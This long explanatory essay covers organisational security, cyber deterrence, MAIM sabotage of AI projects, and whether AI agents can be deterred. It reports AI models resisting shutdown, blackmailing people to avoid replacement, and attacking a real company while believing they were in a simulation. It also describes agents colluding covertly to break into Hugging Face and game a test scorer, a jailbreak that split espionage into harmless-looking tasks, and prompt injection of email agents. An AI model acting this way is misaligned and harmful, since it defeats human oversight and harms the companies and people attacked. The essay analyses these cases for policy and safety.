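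Human judgement sometimes stops an attack. In a UK government test, an AI agent pressed the maintainer of a software project, who decides which changes to accept, to approve malicious code, and he rejected it. Judging code is a maintainer's job, whereas a nurse who opens an email about holiday policy is thinking about other things. But one refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would refuse, and an agent can approach many of them. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that 20 maintainers would all refuse would be only 36 per cent.

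### Bribes and unworkable rules

Lampson gives no figures for how often attackers bribe insiders, and reliable ones would be hard to collect, since neither the attacker nor the insider has much reason to disclose a bribe. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to copy customers' records, and put the likely cost at $180 million to $400 million. In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla employee $1 million to put malicious software on the company's network. The employee reported the offer, and the FBI arrested the man.

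Phishing training does not prevent bribery, because a bribed insider knows what he is doing. Vetting, two-person rules, and limits on how many records one person can open all help.

Unworkable rules also weaken security, though less visibly. Lampson complained that people loosen access rules too far so that they can work. People get round password rules too. When many employers made staff choose a new password every few months, staff made small changes to the old one. In 2010 researchers at the University of North Carolina showed that, given an old password, they could work out the new one within seconds in 41 per cent of cases. The American standards agency NIST has advised against routine password changes since 2017.

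Advice never to click on an unexpected link may have the same defect. The two most successful emails in San Diego claimed to announce changes to the holiday policy and the dress code. Employers do send such announcements, and an employee who followed the advice strictly would miss some of them.

### Accidents in complicated systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening and step in.

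Perrow's leading example was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Perrow thought they had acted reasonably on what they could see, though it was easy to blame them afterwards.

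He was also sceptical of adding safety devices, since each one makes the system more complex. In 1966 a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. He also doubted that one organisation could provide both the strict central control that tight coupling requires and the freedom to improvise that people on the spot need to handle complexity.

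The misconfigured AI tests fit the first half of his theory well. Three conditions together led Opus 4.7 to attack a real company. A fictional company shared its name with the real one, which would have been harmless in a closed environment. The test environment had an open internet connection, which would have mattered less if the model had known about it. The model was also told that it had no internet access, which would have been fine if true. But the tests were less tightly coupled than a reactor. Mythos 5's harmful software was online for about an hour, and Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

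Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, offered a more hopeful view. From the 1980s they studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which ran dangerous, complicated systems with remarkably few accidents. On a carrier, the crew follow a strict hierarchy for routine work, but even a junior sailor can halt a landing if he sees something wrong. The crew check one another's work, practise constantly, and reward people who report their own mistakes. When a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck, the officers sent the aircraft in flight to land ashore, and commended him at a ceremony the next day.

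The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long list of near misses behind an apparently excellent safety record, and thought Perrow's theory explained them better. He also found that organisations often had reasons to hide their mistakes instead of learning from them.

A security team has a harder job than a carrier's crew in two respects. Aircraft land all day, so the crew soon see the results of a mistake, while a security team may wait years for the attack it is preparing for. And an attacker deliberately searches for the combinations of failures that Perrow expected to arise by chance. Regular penetration tests help with both, since they give the team practice and uncover some of the combinations before an attacker does.

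Perrow wanted to abandon only those complicated systems whose accidents would be catastrophic, such as nuclear power, and to make many of the others simpler or more loosely coupled. The cap on outgoing data in the SL5 draft loosens the coupling by giving people time to notice a mistake before the company loses its model.

### Handing decisions to AI

If people are the weakest part of a company's security, the company could give their decisions to AI agents, which don't get tired or rush through email. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 381 emails. It caught 97 per cent of the 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 genuine ones, although 18 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 15 per cent.

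*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that AI agents handling email failed on more than 97 per cent of phishing attempts when researchers chose system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, to make them fail. The paper contrasts this with studies in which between 9 and 20 per cent of people fell for phishing. The comparison sets the worst instructions the researchers could find against people in ordinary conditions, so it gives little support to the claim that agents are more gullible than people in general. The agents' failure rate is still good evidence that their judgement depends heavily on their instructions, which whoever writes them can get wrong.

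Lampson worried about "good but gullible programs" long before AI agents existed. Such a program does no harm on its own but will carry out instructions from a hostile person or another program, and a bad instruction can pass through several of them in turn. AI agents are especially vulnerable because they take instructions in ordinary language, and an email they have to read may contain an attacker's instructions. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that personal agents connected through email and shared documents provide the conditions for a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next.

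Agents can also persist in a false belief. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Mythos 5 recognised that publishing its harmful software would be wrong if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but carried on. Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic takes some encouragement from that, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. Nobody was trying to deceive these models, whereas an attacker could deliberately tell an agent that it was only taking part in a test.

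Attackers can practise on an AI agent in a way they can't on a person. An employee who sees through a phishing email may report it, but anyone who can buy access to the same AI model can try thousands of tricks on it in private and use only the one that works. That trick may then work on every copy of the agent. An email with a 10 per cent chance of fooling each of 1,000 employees will fool about 100 of them, but an email read by 1,000 copies of an agent under the same instructions may fool nearly all of them or none.

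An AI agent has no debts to exploit and no family to threaten, so the usual ways of corrupting an insider don't work on it. But people still control its instructions and weights, and an attacker who bribes one of those people could corrupt every copy at once.

A company loses less to a deceptive email when whoever reads it has little power to do harm. Suppose an agent that answers customers can request refunds, but a separate program issues them only for genuine purchases, once per purchase, and only to the card the customer used. A thief who deceives the agent can get the company to refund a customer who isn't owed the money, but he can't redirect the payment to himself.

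## Whether states can be deterred from attacking with AI or attacking AI projects

Limiting what a deceived employee or AI agent can do makes a break-in less harmful, but it gives an intelligence service no reason to stop trying. Any penalty would have to come from another government. Scholars debated whether such penalties could prevent cyberattacks before AI did any of the hacking.

### The dispute over cyberattacks

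Martin Libicki of RAND made the sceptical case in *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), arguing that a government has to know who attacked it before it retaliates. Radar shows where a missile came from, but a cyberattack may pass through hijacked computers in several countries. Even if the victim is sure, the attacker has to understand what the penalty is for, and other countries may mistake the retaliation for unprovoked aggression unless they see the evidence.

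The government would also struggle to make its response proportionate. The damage from a cyberattack depends on flaws in the target's software and on how fast engineers can restore the target's systems. An operation meant to close a port for a day might do nothing, or might shut a hospital. It might also work only once, because the victim learns which flaw to fix. A poor country with few networks has few targets to attack. Libicki thought the United States should put defence first, and try diplomacy, economic pressure and prosecution before retaliating in kind.

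The political scientist Joseph Nye thought that sceptics of cyber deterrence were borrowing too much from nuclear strategy, where a single failure is a catastrophe. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), he compares cyberattacks to crime, which governments reduce without eliminating, and describes four ways to discourage them. Suppose China considers shutting down American banks. The United States can threaten punishment, which might be sanctions or indictments instead of a cyberattack. It can also make the banks hard to break into and quick to recover (denial). China would share in the damage, because it sells goods to Americans and holds hundreds of billions of dollars in American government debt (entanglement). Finally, norms may restrain China if other countries would think worse of it for attacking civilians. Nye expects the mix to vary with the attacker and the act, since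 entanglement does little to restrain North Korea and no norm forbids spying.

In *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue that threats may prevent cyberattacks that amount to war, but fail against anything smaller. States are in constant contact through their networks, and new flaws keep giving them chances to gain something. If a government would fight over a loss of $50 billion but not over one of $50 million, a rival can take $50 million a thousand times. Fischerkeller and Harknett want governments to continually disrupt their rivals' hacking instead of waiting for attacks. US Cyber Command adopted a version of this in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement".

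### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that it was testing defences for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The hackers were sometimes hindered because login details the model had supposedly found didn't work.

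Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. It named no agency or person and published few technical details that outsiders could check. It closed the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities. A US House committee called the company to testify that December, but the US government announced no indictments or sanctions in the weeks after the disclosure.

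A year later the two governments were on better terms. They had agreed on a board to decide tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That is a policy of denial, and he did not mention a penalty for such attacks.

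The case fits Fischerkeller and Harknett's account, since the campaign was serious but fell far short of an act of war. It also complicates Nye's account. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2015 not to steal trade secrets for their companies' benefit, but the agreement didn't cover ordinary espionage, so the norm was of little use here. Entanglement may even have protected the attacker, because a victim that wants a trade deal has more to lose by retaliating. The group spied on its targets but, as far as anyone has reported, did not try to wreck them, and one campaign can't show how often fear of retaliation has stopped something worse.

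Attribution went better than Libicki might have expected because the hackers rented their AI from a company that could read their instructions. But this advantage lasts only while the best hacking models are on their makers' servers. If an agency runs an open model such as GLM 5.3 on its own computers, the model's maker can't read its instructions. Wildeford and Delaney also warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and habits.

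### What MAIM threatens

Even if states don't go to war over espionage, they might go to war over a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, made this argument in 2025. They expect states to threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

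The argument for deterrence starts from what a rival stands to lose. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists might quickly design weapons that nobody else could match. If it lost control of its AI, other countries would suffer too. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system peacefully. Rivals would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded, and in this argument each state would foresee that and hold back.

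Suppose an American company sets thousands of AI systems to design their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an intelligence recursion and treat it as the clearest case for sabotage. China might begin with spying and protests. It could then secretly interfere with training so that the new model performed worse than expected, and later launch open cyberattacks on the data centres. If the company continued, China could physically attack the data centres and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the United States a chance to back down and more reason to take the next threat seriously.

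Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes some of the harsher steps China might take. It might hire criminals to cut a data centre's fibre-optic cables, or assassinate leading researchers. At the extreme, it could explode a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere, producing an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics across the continental United States.

For this kind of deterrence to work, each side needs to know a good deal about what the other is doing. It has to know where the other's data centres, power lines and suppliers are, and whether a project is approaching the threshold, which it can't tell from outside the building. It also has to know that its own projects are vulnerable, or it has no reason to hold back. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and move towards agreed methods, such as verifying where AI chips are and using AI to help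 inspect data centres.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM the saboteur strikes before the dangerous system exists. Most rungs of the ladder lower p, the chance of success in the attacker's calculation used earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that it therefore doesn't depend on attribution. A company that expects its project to be sabotaged may hold back even if it doesn't know who would do it.

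This reply only partly works. Secret sabotage that looks like a technical fault may delay a project, but it can't serve as a warning that the other side has gone too far, because the other side has to be able to tell who did it. The comparison with Iran is also too favourable, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

### Whether the threat is believable

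Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives odds for each. He thinks it 70 per cent likely that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at 60 per cent. If that happens too, he thinks it 60 per cent likely that the United States will back down and not risk a world war. The chance of all three is

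0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

If each figure were 80 per cent, their product would be 51 per cent, and if each were 50 per cent, it would be 12.5 per cent. Delaney notes that the second and third figures are linked, because China is more likely to attack if it expects the United States to give way.

The United States can try to discourage sabotage in the same way China tries to discourage superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader deciding whether to attack a data centre has to weigh possible domination by a future machine against a nuclear war that could start that week. He might wait, especially if he thought China could catch up by stealing the model. Russia might be bolder, since it has little chance of winning the race and little AI of its own to sabotage.

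### Unclear thresholds and poor visibility

A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI research can become automated gradually. If AI systems do 60 per cent of a company's research in March and 65 per cent in April, it would be strange to start a conflict over that increase, or over a similar one in any later month. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay that gives its author's views and not necessarily the institute's, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. It adds that capabilities tend to improve together. Training a model to write better software probably also makes it better at AI research. Engineers can improve the model further after training, in ways that even they don't fully foresee.

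Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a fully automated research programme is a recognisable threshold, and that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold anyway. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Russian hackers did cut off power to more than 200,000 Ukrainians in 2015, which at least fits the idea that nuclear threats protect the American grid.

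But the grid is an easier case, because everybody notices a blackout. The uncertainty there is mostly about how the United States would respond. With AI research, a rival may not know whether the thing it fears has happened at all, and may have very little time to find out. Sabotage can prevent a recursion from reaching superintelligence only if

time to superintelligence > time to notice + time to decide + time to disrupt

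A state that needs three months to notice the recursion, two to decide and one to act would have three months to spare if the recursion took nine months, but would be far too late if it took three weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections range from months to years, though they also cite David Abecassis, a critic who thinks it could take days or weeks. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so neither estimate is based on experience.

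MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to allow inspections. According to *Refining MAIM*, this is circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something that it needs the inspections to detect. Spying may make the threat credible without inspections, particularly if, as Harris and Harris claim, Chinese intelligence has already penetrated the leading American companies. Even then, the spies' superiors would have to believe the reports, and Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

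*Refining MAIM* recommends a much earlier threshold, such as the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Yudkowsky proposed something similar in *TIME* in 2023, an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it. Factories and data centres are much easier to count than ideas, but the world would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least wait for them. States would also have to threaten force over what most governments now regard as ordinary investment.

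### How long sabotage would delay a project

Sabotage needs to do lasting damage, but engineers can restore a clean copy of a corrupted model, rebuild data centres, spread training across several sites or move it underground. *Refining MAIM* uses the precedent of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and probably affected only about 11 per cent of those within its reach. If a similar attack destroyed 11 per cent of a project's chips, and training speed depended only on the number of chips, a year of training would take about thirteen and a half months.

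Hendrycks and Khoja think current projects are far more fragile than this. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they would be hard to hide underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

Much depends on whether the attacks can continue. In the table, a project needs 12 more months of work, and a rival attacks it every six months.

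| Progress lost in each attack | Time until the project is finished |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 14 months |
| 3 months | 18 months |
| 5 months | 3½ years |
| 6 months | Never |

The rival therefore needs to keep finding attacks that work, though no single attack has to be devastating. Libicki's warning applies because every cyberattack shows the engineers something to fix. A state that runs out of secret methods has to stop or escalate to physical attacks, which carry the greatest risk of war.

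Sabotage on both sides may slow both projects without changing which one is ahead. If the leader needs 12 months, its rival needs 18, and each delays the other by four, they finish in 16 and 22 months and the leader is still six months ahead. The MIRI essay reports that in tabletop exercises about AI races, players representing the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both continue more slowly. A few games are weak evidence about how governments would behave. Even if the lead stayed the same, the extra months could be useful if researchers spent them making the systems safer.

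Even the threat of severe sabotage might not deter a state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100, the project costs 10, and sabotage leaves it a 20 per cent chance of success. It still expects to gain 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 by going ahead. But if both sides would stop, and the government values the resulting safety at 30, a deal is better for it. The threat works much better when combined with an offer to stop too, and *Refining MAIM* recommends research on that combination. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise see MAIM as a route to enforceable agreements, and think it would be useful even against a determined state, which would have to divert money from research to protection.

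### The conflict with strong security

A state can't sabotage a project that it can neither see nor reach, so MAIM conflicts with the strongest kinds of protection. Delaney argues that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should build data centres in remote places, so that attacks kill fewer people, and should not pursue SL5, the level of security meant to stop the most capable states. Rivals could then see what was going on inside and interfere through cyberattacks, which would make them less likely to use missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank security against terrorists above security against superpowers for similar reasons.

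This ranking looks practical on RAND's scale, where a company at SL3 or SL4 should be able to keep out criminals and terrorists, while a top-priority operation by China or the United States could still get in. But the gap in capability between these attackers may not last. The NSA's EternalBlue exploit reached other attackers within a few years, and an open AI model can now build a browser exploit for about $1,000. If a company leaves a weakness unfixed for the sake of international stability, anyone who finds it can use it, including any of the company's own AI systems that is trying to escape.

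Protecting a project from theft conflicts only partly with leaving it open to sabotage, because theft and sabotage require different defenses. A company could limit its outgoing data so tightly that stealing the model would take years, and still have its power lines and cooling plant in plain sight. Satellites can find a building that uses as much electricity as a city. Rivals could then sabotage the project, but neither they nor terrorists would get a copy of the model.

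Protecting model weights from theft would not satisfy everyone who supports MAIM. One commenter who defended the proposal on Wildeford and Delaney's article counted stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rival countries. A sealed laboratory would also hide whether recursive self-improvement had begun. Rivals would then have to rely on inspections, and without inspections, good security could frighten them into attacking early. This risk is a reason to negotiate inspections before building such laboratories, but it doesn't justify leaving the weights where a criminal group can take them.

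### Whether AI could undermine nuclear retaliation

The case for MAIM depends heavily on what superintelligence could do to nuclear weapons. A country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is not helpless, however far behind it is in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja believe a state with superintelligence might be able to take this ability away. Delaney thinks this would be very hard even for an early superintelligence. A nuclear power can isolate its command systems from outside networks, and attempts to block its missile launchers, for example with tiny explosive drones, would probably leave dozens of warheads working.

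An attack would have to be almost perfect to prevent nuclear retaliation. Suppose a country has 300 warheads, and an attack has an independent 99 per cent chance of disabling each one. On average three survive, and the chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance of disabling each warhead, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one survives, and few gains would justify that risk of losing a city.

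The warheads may not fail independently, though. If all 300 rely on the same command network, an attacker who shuts it down might disable them all at once. Nuclear powers have tried to prevent this for decades by giving submarines and bombers separate means of receiving orders, and an attacker using AI would have to defeat all of these at nearly the same time.

AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never enabled one country to destroy another's missiles. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, considers AI that helps one side track the other's mobile missile launchers. The threatened side might fear losing its missiles even if the tracking worked badly. It could then prepare to launch them at the first warning, leaving less time to discover a false alarm. Deterrence depends on each government's confidence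 in its own weapons, which a rival's exaggerated claims about AI could weaken.

### The American and Chinese incident channel

Governments can reduce this kind of danger by talking to each other. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the United States proposed a system for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

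China has its own reasons to want this. One contribution to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* suggests that Beijing fears American companies will build powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them, and leave Chinese networks exposed.

On November 10, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel and that he expected them also to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In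 Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The accounts of the meeting don't report that the channel had opened.

Such a channel could matter most when an AI system attacks somebody without its government's knowledge. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone ordering them to. If they had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. Suppose China investigates 100 serious AI incidents that come from the United States, of which five are deliberate attacks and 95 are accidents, and its investigators judge each one correctly 90 per cent of the time. On average, they will recognise 4.5 of the attacks and mistake 9.5 accidents for attacks, so about two in three of their accusations will be wrong. If honest warnings had already identified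 nine in ten of the accidents, only about one in six accusations would be wrong.

Warnings sent through an AI safety channel between governments have to be believable, because a government that had ordered an attack could also use the channel to call it an accident. Logs from the company involved would help to show which it was, but governments may not have them. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. An American official could therefore learn of an incident from Beijing before hearing about it from the company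 responsible. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI supervision among several ministries and has no specialised central agency for AI safety.

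## Whether AI systems and the people who run them can be deterred

An incident channel lets one government explain to another an attack that an AI system has already carried out. To prevent the attack, a threat would have to influence the AI system itself or the people who built and deployed it. Lampson's burglar is deterred because he can foresee going to prison and wants to avoid it, but an AI system may be able to describe a punishment accurately without having any reason to avoid it.

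### What a threat requires

Suppose an AI agent has a 40 per cent chance of finishing a task honestly, and a 90 per cent chance if it breaks into another company's server. If the agent acts as though finishing were worth 100 points, breaking in raises its expected score by 50. Its owner warns that any agent caught breaking in will lose its computing power. This agent would then miss 20 later tasks worth 40 points each, or 800 points. If it estimates a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the expected loss is 80 points, which is more than the 50 it would gain, so it doesn't break in.

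An AI agent may meet none of the conditions for deterrence. A warning that it could lose later tasks has no effect if it cares only about the present one. The warning also fails if the agent never learns of it, expects to escape notice, or expects the owner to punish some other agent instead.

| What deterrence requires | An employee | An AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that last until the penalty falls | Wants a salary next year | May aim only to finish the present task |
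| Knowledge of the penalty | Has signed a contract and reads the news | Knows what its training and instructions contain |
| An expected chance of being caught | Sees the cameras | May not know whether anyone is watching, or may suspect a test |
| A lasting identity | Has one body and one name | May run as many copies that vanish when the task ends |
| Something to lose | Job, savings and liberty | Perhaps its computing power |

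Developers already penalise AI systems during training, by giving bad behaviour a low score and adjusting the model to make that behaviour less likely. This can work even if the model never foresees a penalty, so it isn't deterrence. The effect of training also may not carry over to new situations. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare the model to a puppy that is scolded for urinating in the living room and concludes that urinating in the bedroom is allowed. A threat could in principle cover new situations too, provided that the system understood the threat and cared about it.

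### The case for penalties aimed at AI

In 2015 Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online market. The program had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police later returned the program and everything it had bought except the drugs.

People had deliberately released that program on an illegal market. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) imagine a harder case, in which a program that buys supplies for student rooms learns from its users to buy other things, and eventually buys Ecstasy. If its developers could not reasonably have foreseen this, there may be nobody to convict, and Abbott and Sarch call such cases Hard AI Crimes. They think that punishing the AI could deter crime and express society's disapproval, and that it could be legally coherent, since the law already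 punishes companies. But they conclude that punishing AI would require radical legal changes, and that modest changes to the criminal law for people, along with wider civil liability, would bring substantially the same benefits.

Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor's *"Hard AI Crime": The Deterrence Turn* (2024) shifts the question from whether a machine can be guilty to whether a penalty can change what the machine does. A machine that weighs the advantages and disadvantages of its actions might respond to a penalty even if nobody could sensibly blame it.

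Arbel and colleagues have developed this idea in the most detail. They argue that penalties for people will often fail because they don't know what their agents are about to do. If a Wal-Mart employee goes on a killing spree, a court may hold the company liable when its managers encouraged him or ignored clear warnings. Usually they did neither, and the employee is best placed to prevent the killings because he only has to refrain from them. The same may be true of an AI agent that makes hundreds of decisions nobody reviews. Reviewing every decision would take so much work that there would be little point in having the agent.

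They also argue that an agent must adapt to obstacles to be useful, so it will also respond to incentives. An agent that finds its computer too slow will move the work to another machine. A fine is another obstacle, and if the easiest way to avoid it is to obey the law, a competent agent will obey. For sceptics, Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation in which readers can change the legal incentives and see how real language models respond. They report that the models change their behaviour when the expected payoffs change, even in unfamiliar situations.

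The simulation is reasonable evidence that models can take a penalty into account when someone tells them about it. It is weaker evidence about an agent ten hours into a difficult task, which would have to think of the penalty unprompted, estimate its chance of being caught, and care about what happens after the task ends.

### Finding the right AI to punish

A penalty also has to fall on the agent that did the harm. Arbel and colleagues show why this can be difficult with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant improve his slow internet connection, and it makes 17 copies of itself and consults AI systems from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, the others report that they followed instructions, and nobody can tell which one made the decision.

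Even a complete record of events might not show whom to punish. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to everything while Betty keeps misbehaving. Copies of an AI agent could be in either position, so whoever sets the penalty has to know which copies share a goal.

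There is some evidence that the prospect of permanent shutdown affects what models do. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In these experiments, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that had already resisted shutdown resisted more.

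Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, and nothing done in its name would count without its digital certificate. An AI agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and would get them through the A-corp. The AI managers would therefore have a reason to avoid paying damages, and to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Badly managed A-corps would eventually run out of money.

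This would give an AI system a lasting identity and something to lose, but an A-corp can't lose more than it owns. Suppose it can make $50,000 from an action that carries a 10 per cent chance of a $2 million damages award. If it has $2 million, its expected loss is $200,000 and it should hold back. If it has only $100,000, its expected loss is $10,000 and it should go ahead. Its managers could keep it poor by passing the profits to its owners, so the law would need to require a minimum amount of capital or insurance. Weeding out bad A-corps would also take time, and one of them could cause a catastrophe first.

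### Why fines and prison may not carry over

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual penalties would affect AI agents at all. Employers and courts influence people by appealing to people's self-interest, but an AI agent may have none. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". Fines and prison would not deter an agent that values neither money nor freedom.

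Developers might be able to give an agent these motives, but Kolt thinks this could backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled somebody else's. An AI travel agent, for example, might book the hotel that paid it the highest commission. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off, which would weaken one of the main ways of stopping it when something went wrong.

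Experiments give this worry some support. In simulated companies, some models that learned they were about to be replaced tried to blackmail the people responsible. The prospect of a loss changed the models' behavior, as deterrence theory would predict, but they used their abilities against the people who could impose it. A burglar who fears prison may also threaten a witness, and the law relies on most burglars being unable to succeed.

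Kolt also points out that a lot of harm from AI agents comes from incompetence. If a customer service agent gives a wrong answer because the question is new to it, threatening it won't help it find the right one. Punishing the company for such mistakes may still be useful, because the company can test the agent better or give it less to do.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers AI systems more capable than people. He expects developers and users to resist building in penalties that could cost them business. He also argues that people may be unable to disable or destroy a sufficiently capable system. Even if they could, its motives might be so unlike those of people or companies that threatening to do so would not deter it.

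He then considers an alternative from legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the law from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about what will happen to him. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that many people take an "internal point of view", judging their own and other people's conduct by the law. An AI system with that attitude would obey even when nobody was watching. It might also respect a law's purpose, which penalties can't ensure. Schneier has imagined an AI given all the world's financial data and laws and told to make as much money as it legally can. He expects it to find loopholes, some of them beyond human understanding. The threat of punishment wouldn't stop it from using them, because it would be breaking no law.

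Nobody knows how to build Hart's attitude into an AI system reliably, as Kolt acknowledges. It would also be hard to tell a system that had it from one that merely behaved well during tests. But at least this approach doesn't require developers to make a system fear loss and then hope that it responds by obeying.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reconstructs the attack from reports by OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. OpenAI was running a test of hacking skills with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had turned an internal software store into a message board. About 1,200 of them used it between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than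 70,000 messages and files, mostly about the unsolved tasks. About 700 took part in the attack. They reached the open internet, found exposed login details, and gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems.

The three organisations disagree about the motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had hoped to find the answers on its servers. METR found that they most often joined out of curiosity about how the test was scored, hoping to trick the scorer. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the right answer but wrote that they also needed to look as if they had used the intended method, though the scorer never checked the method.

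METR found that some agents joined even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the activity was outside the limits of their task. One agent hesitated, then went ahead after another posted that authorisation had arrived. Others refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't". The roughly 500 agents on the board that didn't take part can't all be counted as refusals, since some may never have considered joining.

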